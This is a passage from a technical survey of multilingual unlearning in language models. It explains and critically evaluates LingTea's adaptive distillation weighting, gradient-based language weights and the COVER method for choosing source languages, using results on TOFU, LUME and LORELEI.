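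$$L_{\text{distil}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

In this formula, $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before token $x_t$. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they diverge. The other loss, $L_{\text{LM}}$, is ordinary training on the retain text. A weight $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 sets the mixture:

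$$L_r=\kappa\,L_{\text{distil}}+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{LM}},\qquad \kappa=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

$\kappa$ is the original model's confidence, measured as the average probability it gives to the actual tokens. Choi and colleagues reasoned that the original model is a good teacher only in languages it learned well.

Suppose the original model has a confidence of 0.7 on a French retain sentence and 0.2 on its Telugu translation. The French retain loss is then 70 percent distillation and 30 percent ordinary training, while the Telugu loss is 20 percent distillation and 80 percent ordinary training.

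For a single token, mixing the two losses is equivalent to training towards a mixture of the original model's prediction and certainty about the correct token. If the original probability of the correct token equals $\kappa$, its target probability is $\kappa^2+(1-\kappa)$. The target is 0.79 in French, where the original probability is 0.7, and 0.84 in Telugu, where it is 0.2. LingTea therefore mostly preserves the model's original predictions in French, but in Telugu it mostly teaches the model to predict the retain text.

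LingTea, which Choi and colleagues describe as giving languages different weights, applies the weight $\kappa$ only to the retain loss. The forget loss has no such weight, so LingTea treats a Telugu forget sentence just like a French one. It computes $\kappa$ for each retain text rather than fixing it for each language, so two French sentences can have different values, and all the tokens in a sentence share one value.

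Training alternates between an update on forget text and an update on retain text, which Choi and colleagues found more stable than minimising the sum of the two losses directly.

In their experiments, the values of $\kappa$ were probably lower and closer together than 0.7 and 0.2. BLOOM-3B's top guess was correct for about 41 percent of tokens in French test sentences and 27 percent in Telugu. If the model's probabilities were well calibrated, its average confidence couldn't exceed those accuracies. The retain loss would then have been mostly the ordinary training loss, even in French.

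### LingTea's original results

Choi and colleagues tested LingTea on BLOOM and XGLM, another early multilingual model, using versions with at most 3 billion parameters. These results too are mainly of historical interest, because the models are small and old and the text is general-domain. The main test used 32 forget sentences from FLORES-200 in ten languages. For each method, they looked for settings that minimised memorisation accuracy while keeping perplexity on other text close to its original level.

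The table shows their results for BLOOM-3B, averaged over three runs. The first three columns give memorisation accuracy (%) on the forget sentences, and the last two give perplexity on other FLORES sentences, where a rise means damage. The high-resource languages are French, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic and Vietnamese, and the low-resource languages are Basque, Urdu, Telugu and Swahili. GradDiff corresponds to the baseline that Choi and colleagues call GradAscent+.

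| Method | English | High-resource | Low-resource | Perplexity, English | Perplexity, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 35.8 | 35.1 | 27.2 | 42.7 | 154.9 |
| GradDiff | 25.5 | 24.1 | 15.0 | 54.5 | 311.8 |
| Gradient ascent with distillation only | 21.3 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 334.8 | 785.1 |
| LingTea | 17.8 | 21.0 | 17.0 | 51.0 | 233.0 |
| LingTea, one language at a time | 13.8 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 49.5 | 162.0 |

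LingTea lowered English accuracy from 35.8 to 17.8 percent, while GradDiff lowered it only to 25.5 percent. LingTea also raised English perplexity slightly less. But in the low-resource languages, which LingTea was meant to help, GradDiff lowered accuracy further, to 15.0 percent against LingTea's 17.0. The gap was widest in Telugu, where GradDiff reached 15.2 percent and LingTea 20.3. LingTea still preserved the model's general ability in these languages better, as its lower perplexity shows.

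The comparison with pure distillation, which fixes $\kappa$ at 1, supports the same conclusion. LingTea's accuracy on the forget sentences was only half a point lower than pure distillation's in both groups of non-English languages, but its perplexity on other text was far lower. Mixing in ordinary training therefore seems to have helped mainly by preserving the model's fluency. Choi and colleagues also tried other fixed values of $\kappa$ on BLOOM-3B and found that the adaptive version gave the lowest accuracy on forget sentences in English and in both non-English groups, which supports the adaptive weight, though only for one model.

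On both measures, unlearning one language at a time worked better than drawing languages at random. Choi and colleagues call the one-language scores a "pseudo" upper bound. These scores seem to come from a separate run for each language, in which case no single model achieved them all. Each run could also devote every update to one language, while random draws gave each language about a tenth of the updates. With the larger XGLM model, the difference was small in English (19.7 percent one language at a time and 19.9 with random draws) but larger in the low-resource languages (18.9 and 23.1). The experiment did not test batches containing every language, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from drawing languages at random.

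It is also unclear whether lower scores were better. BLOOM-3B predicted the English forget sentences no better than sentences outside the forget set, so a retain-only oracle would probably have scored close to 36 percent in English, well above LingTea's 17.8 percent. The methods made the model unusually bad at predicting 32 ordinary sentences. This shows that they can target specific text, but not that they removed something the model had memorised.

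In another test, the models had to complete factual statements from BMLAMA-53. LingTea reduced the accuracy of BLOOM-3B on English forget facts from 50.0 to 19.8 percent. GradDiff reduced it to 16.7 percent, but also lowered accuracy on other English facts from 46.6 to 40.8 percent, while LingTea left it at 47.1. In the high-resource languages, LingTea raised accuracy on other facts from 26.8 to 32.0 percent. Unlearning can't have added those facts, so training with the retain loss probably made the model better at completing this kind of statement. A model can therefore lose some knowledge even when its score stays stable or rises.

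Unlearning in several languages at once barely reduced the smallest XGLM model's accuracy on the English facts, from 28.1 to 25.0 percent, or from nine of the 32 facts to eight. Unlearning in English alone reduced it to 5.2 percent, but perplexity on other English facts rose from 152.8 to 1,249. Choi and colleagues suggest that sampling some languages more often might help in such cases, although they didn't test this.

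Larger forget sets were also harder to unlearn. When Choi and colleagues used up to four times as many forget sentences, accuracy on those sentences stopped falling, and splitting them into smaller groups to unlearn one after another didn't help. They suspect that the number of languages multiplies the difficulty, since 128 sentences in ten languages make 1,280 texts to forget.

*μ²-Bench* (Hwang, Kim et al., 2026) found that LingTea outperformed three standard methods in most comparisons on newer and larger models. One of the three, GradDiff, has essentially the same losses as LingTea with $\kappa$ fixed at 0. But none of the three methods mixed distillation and ordinary training in fixed proportions, so the comparison doesn't show whether LingTea's advantage came from adapting the weight or from adding distillation.

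### Weighting the forget loss by shared gradients

Skow and colleagues weighted the forget loss over a fixed set of source languages, looking for weights that would help forgetting transfer to held-out languages. Their method needs no forget examples in the held-out languages, but it does need harmless parallel text in them, which they took from the retain set.

The method compares gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the loss fastest. If an example has similar gradients in English and Spanish, an update that makes the English answer less likely should also make the Spanish one less likely. For each source language $s$ and held-out language $t$, Skow and colleagues compute an affinity score:

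$$C_{s,t}=\frac{1}{nB}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\max\big(0,\cos(g_{i,s,b},\,g_{i,t,b})\big)$$

In this formula, $g_{i,s,b}$ is the gradient for calibration example $i$ in language $s$, restricted to block $b$ of the model's $B$ blocks of layers. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula counts negative cosines as zero, so it doesn't penalise a pair of languages whose updates work against each other in some blocks.

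The next step is to choose weights $\pi_s$ that make the worst-covered held-out language as well covered as possible:

$$\pi^\star=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t}\ \sum_{s}\pi_s\,C_{s,t},\qquad 0.20\le\pi_s\le0.45,\quad \sum_s\pi_s=1$$

The following example uses invented affinities, with English, Arabic and Chinese as source languages.

| Held-out language | English | Arabic | Chinese | Coverage, equal weights | Coverage, chosen weights |
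|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.333 | 0.355 |
| Russian | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.317 | 0.355 |
| Spanish | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.433 | 0.480 |

With equal weights, Russian has the lowest coverage. English has the highest affinity with every held-out language, so it gets the maximum allowed weight of 0.45. Shifting the remaining 0.55 toward Arabic helps Russian, while shifting it toward Chinese helps Japanese. The best compromise gives Arabic 0.30 and Chinese 0.25, which covers Russian and Japanese equally well. Without the upper limit, the method would put even more weight on English. The lower limit ensures that every source language gets some weight.

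Skow and colleagues then multiply each language's forget loss by its weight times $K$, the number of source languages. With three languages, the weights 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 become 1.35, 0.90 and 0.75. These average 1, so the overall forget loss stays roughly the same size. The retain loss is unchanged, so the balance between forgetting and retaining shifts in each language. In English, the forget loss is multiplied by 1.35 with no matching increase in the loss that protects retained facts.

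The affinity scores are only a proxy because they come from ordinary training gradients on retained facts, computed before unlearning starts. The actual run uses SimNPO on different facts and changes the model as it goes, so the weights have to be tested in unlearning runs to see whether they help.

### What the weights changed

Skow and colleagues compared the calculated weights with equal weights in Qwen3 and Llama 3, using three paired training orders and the same stopping rule. All the models had learned the facts in English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. The table gives percentages, and every column except the second covers all six languages. Retained recall is the share of answers to retained questions that state the fact in full.

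| Model and source languages | Weights | Full leakage | Full leakage, held-out languages | Gibberish | Retained recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English/Arabic/Chinese | Equal | 34.44 | 39.00 | 0.63 | 80.56 |
| | Calculated | 25.65 | 29.59 | 0.43 | 81.44 |
| Qwen, English/Arabic/Japanese | Equal | 34.33 | 41.33 | 2.26 | 82.78 |
| | Calculated | 29.61 | 35.70 | 3.91 | 83.78 |
| | English-heavy | 31.67 | 38.85 | 3.11 | 80.67 |
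| | Arabic and Japanese swapped | 30.94 | 36.70 | 2.17 | 85.00 |
| Llama, English/Arabic/Japanese | Equal | 31.76 | 42.59 | 5.69 | 85.78 |
| | Calculated | 26.33 | 37.00 | 18.48 | 87.33 |

The calculated weights gave their best result on Qwen with English, Arabic and Chinese. They reduced full leakage from 34.44 to 25.65 percent, but about a quarter of the answers still disclosed everything. Gibberish also fell slightly, and recall of retained facts improved slightly.

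In Llama, leakage fell from 31.76 to 26.33 percent, but gibberish rose from 5.69 to 18.48 percent. An answer that turns into gibberish usually stops leaking, so the extra gibberish could account for the whole drop in leakage. Most of the extra gibberish was in the source languages, where the published averages imply a rise from about 11 to 31 percent. Recall of retained facts didn't suffer, which suggests that the damage was concentrated on questions about the forgotten authors. A user who asks about one of these authors in English, Arabic or Japanese would still often get nonsense.

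Two control runs help show how much of the benefit came from the calculation itself. The first used English-heavy weights, 0.45 for English and 0.275 each for Arabic and Japanese, which require no gradient measurements. In Qwen, these reduced leakage by 2.7 points, compared with 4.7 for the calculated weights. The second control used the calculated weights but swapped those of Arabic and Japanese. If it mattered which of these two languages had the larger weight, the swap should have removed much of the benefit, but leakage still fell by 3.4 points. The swapped weights also led to less gibberish and better retained recall than the calculated ones.

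So the calculation's choice between Arabic and Japanese accounts for at most about 1.3 points, or 1.0 in the held-out languages. Even that could be noise, because in a related experiment on Qwen, the benefit of choosing better source languages, measured in residual access, had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points across training orders. The result for the English-heavy weights may be another sign of noise. If the calculation gave English the maximum weight of 0.45, as the choice of control suggests, the English-heavy weights lie exactly halfway between the calculated and swapped weights, yet they led to more leakage than either.

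The stopping rule may explain why all three sets of unequal weights beat equal ones, since it sets a 90 percent minimum for every source language. A language with a lower weight probably takes longer to reach that minimum, and the model keeps unlearning in the others in the meantime. The unequal runs may therefore have trained for longer, or unlearned more aggressively, overall.

Leakage in the source languages fits this explanation. For Qwen with English, Arabic and Chinese as source languages, the published averages imply a drop from about 30 to 22 percent, nearly as large as in the held-out languages. If the weights had only helped forgetting spread to other languages, leakage in the source languages should have changed much less. One would also expect a longer or harsher run to produce gibberish, as happened with Llama.

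The controls cover only Qwen with English, Arabic and Japanese, so neither the largest improvement nor the Llama results have a similar check. Skow and colleagues conclude that the results don't establish a generally better weighting rule, and they use equal weights by default.

### Changing the weights during training

Both LingTea and the gradient method use the original model to set their weights, so the weights don't reflect changes during unlearning. *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains* (2026) instead updates the weights during training, but its goal is to improve a model's performance across many languages. It compares two rules for choosing which languages to sample more often. One uses gradients, and the other balances trying out languages against returning to those that have helped most. For each model, the two rules favoured roughly the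 same five languages, and the result was consistent across random seeds.

The favoured languages differed between models. In Gemma 2 9B, all but Malay were low-resource, while in XLM-R they included better-resourced languages such as Hebrew. If unlearning behaves similarly, language weights that work for one model may not work for another. That would be consistent with the different results for Qwen and Llama.

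For unlearning, the progress score that the stopping rule already computes could guide the weights. The engineer could sample the slowest source language more often until it catches up. This would counter a problem that fixed unequal weights may cause, where one language lags while the model over-forgets in the rest. However, the slowest language may be one in which the model barely knew the facts, or one with poor translations. Its progress score would then be unreliable, and extra updates could do more harm than good. A cap on the weights, like the 0.45 limit that Skow and colleagues use, would reduce that risk.

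Any test of such a scheme should include an equal-weight run with the same number of updates as the weighted run, as well as one that follows the stopping rule. If the equal-weight run with matched updates does just as well, the benefit came from extra training and the engineer doesn't need the weights.

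## Choosing which few languages to train on

Before weighting the source languages, an engineer has to choose them. A model may handle a hundred languages, while the budget may cover forget examples in only three. Skow and colleagues call this problem language-budgeted unlearning. Given a set of languages $\mathcal{L}$ and a budget of $K$ source languages, the aim is to find the set $S$ that leaves the least residual access in the other languages:

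$$S^\star=\arg\min_{S\subset\mathcal{L},\ |S|=K}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|-K}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{L}\setminus S}R_t(S)$$

Here $R_t(S)$ is the residual access on the native route of held-out language $t$ after unlearning in the languages of $S$.

Testing every possible set of training languages is rarely practical. Six languages give only 20 sets of three, but the 174 language–script pairs in the benchmark give 862,924. Testing a set also requires forget questions in the held-out languages, which an engineer on a budget doesn't have. The engineer therefore has to predict which set will work best.

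The three languages that work best individually may not make the best set of three. English was the best single source in eight of the nine models that Skow and colleagues tested. But when the six candidates were English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, the worst set of three in one training order included both English and Spanish in all three model families. Xiang and colleagues found that forgetting transfers best between languages that share a script and family, which suggests a reason. Forgetting probably spreads from English and Spanish to many of the same languages, so training on the second adds little.

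### What is known from teaching models new tasks

Researchers faced a similar choice when they trained a model on a task in a few languages and hoped it would learn the task in others. *Analysis of Multi-Source Language Training in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2024) compared all 35 sets of three languages from a pool of seven widely used ones on five tasks, using the same total amount of training data. The best and worst sets differed by as much as 10 points. On two tests of commonsense reasoning, training on the worst set gave lower scores than training on a single language.

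The three languages with the most pretraining data worked poorly as a training set, ranking between 12th and 31st out of 35 possible sets on the five tasks. The three that differed most in syntax, according to the URIEL database, ranked between 2nd and 7th. Sets with three writing systems also scored higher on average than sets with only one, by 3.7 points on one task and about a point or less on the other four. Lim and colleagues add that all of the best sets mixed at least two writing systems, but this is weak evidence because 31 of the 35 sets do.

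Training on a varied set of languages doesn't guarantee transfer to the held-out languages, since the training languages can be far from each other and from all the others. *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer Learning with Multiple Source and Target Languages* (2024) addresses this by grouping languages by linguistic distance and training on the most central language of each group. This approach depends on linguistic distance predicting transfer well, but it predicts the transfer of forgetting only weakly, as the correlations of 0.40 or less with syntactic distance showed.

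The model's internal representations may be a better guide. Ebrahimi, Wiemerslage and von der Wense (2025), in *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer*, take each word fragment of a text in the target language and find the five most similar fragments in the candidate source languages. The language with the most matches ranks first. They compared this method with LangRank, a ranker from *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning* (2019) that uses features such as shared vocabulary and word order. In their hardest part-of-speech labelling test, the five top-ranked sources gave an average accuracy of 73.4 percent, compared with 58.7 percent for LangRank's choices.

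This method ranks individual sources, so it doesn't account for overlap between them. Choosing languages by their representations can also give poor results. Lim and colleagues tried picking the three languages whose average representations were furthest apart, and the resulting sets ranked anywhere from 4th to 34th. An average over a whole language may mostly reflect which language it is, and be a poor measure of whether the model represents the same fact similarly in two languages.

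### How COVER scores a set of languages

COVER, the selection method of Skow and colleagues, compares individual sentences instead. It uses the fine-tuned model before any unlearning and harmless examples from the retain set in every candidate language. For TOFU, it uses two separate groups of 100 examples. COVER needs no forget examples in the held-out languages.

The engineer first runs each example through the model in each language and records the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each block of layers outputs, at the last token of the prompt. For a source language $s$ and a held-out language $t$, $a_{s,t}(i,j)$ is the cosine similarity between the hidden states of example $i$ in $s$ and example $j$ in $t$, averaged over all blocks.

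The next step is to calculate a margin for each example. This is its similarity to its own translation minus its similarity to the closest wrong example in the held-out language:

$$\delta_{s\to t}(i)=a_{s,t}(i,i)-\max_{j\neq i}a_{s,t}(i,j)$$

Suppose an English question has a similarity of 0.95 to its Japanese translation and 0.94 to a Japanese question about something else. The margin is only 0.01, so the model barely distinguishes the translation from the unrelated question. Similarities of 0.70 and 0.50 would give a larger margin of 0.20, even though both are lower.

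The margin builds on a measure from *Converging to a Lingua Franca* (Zeng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which subtracts the average similarity of sentences with different meanings from the average similarity of translations. COVER's comparison with the closest wrong example is stricter. Zeng and colleagues also found that the middle layers of the BLOOM model respond more to meaning, while the first and last layers respond more to the language itself. COVER averages over all layers, so using only the middle layers might predict transfer better, but that would need testing.

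Averaging the margins over the examples in each group, and then over the two groups, gives a single score $M_{s\to t}$ for each ordered pair of languages. The English-to-Japanese score can differ from the Japanese-to-English score because the wrong examples always come from the held-out language.

The last step is to score whole sets. Each held-out language gets the score of its best source, and the set's score is the average over the held-out languages, $T(S)$:

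$$c_t(S)=\max_{s\in S}M_{s\to t},\qquad F(S)=\frac{1}{|T(S)|}\sum_{t\in T(S)}c_t(S)$$

Skow and colleagues call this version fixed coverage. It picks the set with the highest $F(S)$, on the assumption that one well-matched source is enough for a held-out language.

The average excludes source languages, so a set can improve its score by including a language to which unlearning transfers poorly from every other language. This is reasonable because training then targets that language directly and the stopping rule checks the result. The formula also weights all held-out languages equally. An engineer whose users mostly write in two of them could weight the average by use instead.

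### An example with two source languages

The following margins are invented. The budget allows training on two of the four languages, and the last column is each row's average, which shows how well that language would do alone.

| Source | To English | To Spanish | To Japanese | To Chinese | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Spanish | 0.60 | – | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
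| Japanese | 0.20 | 0.20 | – | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Chinese | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | – | 0.33 |

English and Spanish are the two best single sources, but as a pair they score only 0.30, because the best margin they give for either Japanese or Chinese is 0.30, from English. English and Japanese score 0.60 as a pair, because English gives a margin of 0.60 for Spanish and Japanese gives 0.60 for Chinese.

All four pairs that combine a European language with an East Asian one have the same score, so fixed coverage can't be used to choose between them. Japanese and Chinese together have the lowest score, 0.20.

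### Learning from past unlearning runs

Skow and colleagues also built a learned version inspired by LangRank, and "COVER" in their results refers to this learned version. It describes each set with six features instead of one. The table gives the feature values for three pairs from the example.

| Feature | English and Spanish | English and Japanese | Spanish and Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean coverage of held-out languages | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
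| Lowest coverage | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation of coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean margin, all source–held-out pairs | 0.275 | 0.425 | 0.413 |
| Lowest margin, all source–held-out pairs | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean of each held-out language's two best margins | 0.275 | 0.425 | 0.413 |

The extra features can break ties. If higher mean margins were associated with better forgetting in the past, English and Japanese would now rank above Spanish and Japanese. With two sources, the last feature is the same as the fourth. With three sources, it leaves out each held-out language's weakest source.

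The ranker puts the features on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. To find the weights, Skow and colleagues compared pairs of sets from earlier unlearning runs. If set $A$ left less residual access than set $B$, the basic logistic loss for that pair is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(F(A)-F(B))}\right)$$

which is small when $A$ has the higher score. They gave some comparisons more weight than others and penalised large feature weights. They also compared sets only within the same model, list of candidate languages and deletion request, so the ranker didn't have to account for some models or facts being harder to unlearn than others.

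The ranker's training data consisted of 180 results, one for each combination of 20 sets and nine models. Each result was the average of five unlearning runs with the training examples in different orders, for a total of 900 runs. Anyone who uses the ranker can skip these runs if the weights also work for their model and languages.

### How much the choice matters

The nine models came from fine-tuning each of three model families, Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, separately on three lists of six languages. The script-diverse list has English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. The Latin-script list has English, German, Indonesian, Swahili, Turkish and Vietnamese. The third has English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili. Skow and colleagues call it low-resource, although their own classification puts only Nepali in that category.

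They ran SimNPO with equal weights on all 20 sets of three languages and measured residual access in the other three. The table gives residual access in percent, averaged over five training orders. The last column shows how well the rankings of the 20 sets agreed between orders, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

| Languages | Model | Best set | Average set | Worst set | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
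| Script-diverse | Qwen | 33.6 | 41.9 | 52.9 | 0.81 |
| | Aya | 31.4 | 41.4 | 54.2 | 0.85 |
| | Llama | 46.2 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 0.66 |
| Low-resource | Qwen | 34.3 | 48.6 | 65.9 | 0.89 |
| | Aya | 28.9 | 39.9 | 59.0 | 0.88 |
| | Llama | 33.4 | 48.7 | 65.0 | 0.81 |
| Latin-script | Qwen | 28.0 | 33.0 | 41.5 | 0.41 |
| | Aya | 20.4 | 25.0 | 30.1 | 0.45 |
| | Llama | 28.8 | 34.7 | 47.4 | 0.20 |

The best sets of training languages left 14.0 to 31.4 percent less residual access than the average set. In the low-resource list, the worst sets left about twice as much as the best. Even the best sets left 20 to 46 percent of the access in the held-out languages.

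The worst sets in the low-resource list fit the coverage idea fairly well. Skow and colleagues name the sets for only one training order. In that order, Aya's worst set was English, Hausa and Swahili, which all use the Latin alphabet. The worst sets for Qwen and Llama contained both Hindi and Nepali, which are related and share the Devanagari script. The best sets are harder to explain by coverage, since Llama's was English, Hausa and Hindi.

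Part of the best sets' advantage is luck, because the lowest of 20 noisy results tends to be lower than that set's usual result. In that single training order, the best set for Qwen in the low-resource list left 77.5 percent less residual access than average, but over five orders the best set's advantage was 29.4 percent.

A fairer test is to pick the best set using four training orders and measure it on the fifth. Skow and colleagues did this with the low-resource list on two TOFU requests, each with 400 question-and-answer pairs that they had not used to develop the method. The chosen sets beat the average by 5.7 to 10.6 percentage points and did better in all 30 tests, so the differences between sets are real.

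The Latin-script rankings were much less stable, with agreement of only 0.20 to 0.45. The median gap between two sets was also smaller, at 2.4 to 3.1 points compared with 7.6 to 11.3 in the low-resource list, so random variation between runs could easily change their order. For languages that share the Latin alphabet, an engineer might do better to choose those with the most reliable translations. But a poor choice can still do harm. Llama's worst Latin-script set left 12.7 points more access than the average one.

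### Results on new deletion requests

Skow and colleagues then tested COVER on the two new requests, A and B. They compared it with fixed coverage and with reusing the set that had worked best on an earlier request. The table shows how many more percentage points of residual access each method removed than the average set did, with standard deviations over five training orders. The last column gives the result of picking the best set on four training orders of the same request and testing it on the fifth.

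| Model and request | Average set | Fixed coverage | Past best set | COVER | Best on four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, A | 39.2 | 10.7 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 2.4 | same as fixed | 10.6 |
| Aya, B | 36.6 | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 9.4 ± 2.1 | same as fixed | 9.8 |
| Qwen, A | 49.9 | 6.7 ± 3.1 | 5.7 ± 1.9 | same as fixed | 7.1 |
| Qwen, B | 47.1 | 6.1 ± 4.3 | 4.4 ± 3.0 | same as fixed | 5.7 |
| Llama, A | 48.7 | 3.7 ± 3.8 | 11.3 ± 4.3 | 3.8 ± 6.9 | 9.2 |
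| Llama, B | 49.9 | 6.2 ± 4.0 | 7.5 ± 4.0 | 7.5 ± 1.9 | 9.3 |

COVER reduced residual access by between 7.8 percent (Llama, A) and 27.3 percent (Aya, A) compared with the average set. For Aya and Qwen, it did about as well as the approach in the last column, which requires 80 unlearning runs and forget examples in all six languages. Fixed coverage requires only harmless text and one pass through the model per example.

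The results for Llama are weaker. On request A, COVER's gain of 3.8 points had a standard deviation of 6.9, so it may not have helped. Reusing the past best set removed about three times as much. Averaged over all six tests, reuse removed 7.5 points, COVER 7.4 and fixed coverage 7.2. The three methods are therefore about equally good on average, although they suit different models.

It makes sense for a company that keeps the same model and receives many deletion requests to test all the language sets once on invented facts and reuse the best one. The ranking of sets on each new request correlated at 0.67 to 0.95 with the ranking on another request, so a set that worked well before will usually do well again. But the best set can change. For Qwen on request B, only one of the top five sets was the same, while two random top fives out of 20 would share 1.25 on average.

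The test conditions were also favourable. All six tests used the low-resource list, where the sets differed most and the rankings were most stable. The ranker had also been trained on the same model families and 20 sets, though on a different request. The range of 7.8 to 27.3 percent may therefore be too optimistic for other languages, especially for a list of languages that all use the Latin alphabet.

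### COVER against the three best single languages

Skow and colleagues also unlearned in each of the six script-diverse languages separately, ranked the languages by how much access remained in the other five, and trained on the top three together. The top three were English, Russian and Spanish for Aya, and English, Spanish and Chinese for Qwen and Llama. This method requires 18 preliminary runs per model and forget examples in all six languages.

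COVER selected Japanese, Spanish and Chinese for Aya, and English, Arabic and Japanese for Qwen and Llama. The table compares the answers the models then generated, averaged over all six languages and three training orders. The random sets are three arbitrary combinations used as a control.

| Model | Selection | Full leakage (%) | Retained recall (%) | Gibberish (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | Random sets | 29.4 | 69.5 | 1.5 |
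| | Three best singles | 29.8 | 70.3 | 4.1 |
| | COVER | 25.6 | 71.4 | 4.4 |
| Qwen | Random sets | 27.3 | 75.2 | 2.4 |
| | Three best singles | 25.2 | 72.9 | 1.7 |
| | COVER | 25.2 | 71.6 | 2.9 |
| Llama | Random sets | 28.5 | 73.8 | 11.1 |
| | Three best singles | 32.4 | 74.1 | 7.1 |
| | COVER | 25.7 | 79.6 | 9.3 |

The three languages that worked best individually did no better as a set than random sets in Aya and did worse in Llama, despite the 18 extra runs. This is good evidence that languages that work well alone don't necessarily work well together. COVER's advantage over this set held in all three training orders in Llama, for both leakage and retained recall, and in two of the three in Aya.

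COVER produced slightly more gibberish than the three best singles in every family, which could explain some of the lower leakage. It doesn't explain all of the drop in Aya and Llama, because the share of answers that were readable, used the requested language and disclosed nothing rose by 4.6 points in Aya and 5.6 in Llama.

For Qwen, the two selections tied on full leakage, which is surprising because English, Spanish and Chinese had been its worst set for residual access in one of the main experiment's training orders. Part of the mismatch arises because full leakage is averaged over all six languages, including the three source languages, while residual access here covers only the other three. Even so, less residual access doesn't always mean fewer leaks in the answers that users see.

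### Documents instead of invented authors

TOFU's short questions may not represent longer texts, so Skow and colleagues also tested COVER on LUME, a benchmark that contains short novels, biographies with personal details and real biographies from Wikipedia. They trained Qwen to forget 173 groups of documents, using the script-diverse languages, and fixed each method's choice of languages before training.

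| Selection | Source languages | Rank in each of two runs | Residual access (%) | Extra loss on retained text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average set | – | – | 40.8 | 0 |
| Fixed coverage | Japanese, Spanish, Chinese | 7th, 10th | 39.3 | −3.2 |
| Past best set | Arabic, English, Japanese | 11th, 5th | 38.8 | −1.8 |
| COVER | English, Japanese, Russian | 1st, 1st | 32.1 | +1.3 |

COVER selected the best of the 20 sets in both runs and reduced residual access by 21.3 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for fixed coverage and 4.9 percent for the past best set. This is the strongest evidence for the learned ranker. On the earlier TOFU requests, COVER chose the same set as fixed coverage in four of six tests and improved on it by only 0.1 and 1.3 points in the other two.

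The evidence is still limited, since it comes from one request, one model and two training runs. The last column of the table shows how much more probability the model lost on retained text than with the average set. By this measure, COVER did slightly more damage than average, while the other two methods did less. Compared with fixed coverage, COVER removed 7.1 more points of residual access but lost 4.5 more points on retained text. An engineer who cared mainly about preserving the model might prefer fixed coverage here.

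The benefit was much smaller on the human-translated LORELEI news documents. COVER again chose the same languages as fixed coverage. It reduced residual access by 6.1 percent in Aya and 2.6 percent in Qwen when the prompt was the beginning of a document, and by 2.0 and 0.9 percent when the prompt came from the middle.

These percentages and the published point reductions imply that, for prompts from the beginning of a document, unlearning with an average set of source languages left roughly 75 percent of the access to the content in Aya and 89 percent in Qwen. Choosing the set with COVER would have lowered those figures only to about 71 and 87 percent. Most of the content therefore remained accessible in the held-out languages either way.

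The models' writing about retained documents also got worse. Its chrF++ score, which measures overlap with the correct text, was 5.6 points lower in Aya and 1.8 points lower in Qwen than with the average set. In Aya, the probability of retained text had barely changed, so a check of probability alone would have missed the decline.

Skow and colleagues present LORELEI as evidence from real documents for choosing source languages by coverage. The gains appeared in both training orders, but they are small enough that a practitioner might reasonably put the retained text first. It isn't clear whether the benefit shrank because the documents are longer, because human translators follow the original less closely, or because the list of languages differed.

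### How far the results generalise

All of this evidence comes from the team that invented COVER and published it in September 2026, and no independent replication seems to have appeared since. The models tested have about 3 to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Larger models may represent a fact more similarly across languages, as Zeng and colleagues observed in the models they studied. If so, the choice of source languages might matter less for larger models, but nobody has tested this with COVER.

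The experiments also used only SimNPO, with updates to the whole model. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, found that the choice of training languages made almost no difference when they updated a single layer of Llama 3.1 with RMU. Training on English, Spanish and Portuguese reduced accuracy on forgotten chemistry questions to about 1 percent across seven languages and left accuracy on retained questions at about 55 percent. Training on German, French and Italian gave about 1 and 54 percent.

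The comparison is weaker evidence against COVER than it looks. Both sets consist of European languages written in the Latin alphabet, and Skow and colleagues found that differences between sets were least stable among such languages. Accuracy near zero also leaves little room for one set to beat another, and it is below the 3 to 12 percent the model scored before it learned the material. A better test would compare a set such as English, Spanish and Portuguese with one such as English, Arabic and Japanese, and stop both runs when they reach the same amount of forgetting in the source languages.

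## Directing the update at parts of the model that languages share

COVER and the weighting methods determine which languages supply the forget examples, but the update can still change any part of the model. Another approach restricts the update to a part that many languages use. If the model uses the same component to recall an author's birthplace in English, Hindi and Spanish, changing that component might make it forget the birthplace in all three, even if the forget examples are only in English.

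The middle layers are the natural place to look for parts that languages share, since they respond more to meaning than to language, as Zeng and colleagues found in BLOOM. Of the two methods below, UNLEARN looks for shared directions in the model's weights, and MUTE picks a single layer where languages overlap.

### Subtracting directions from the weights

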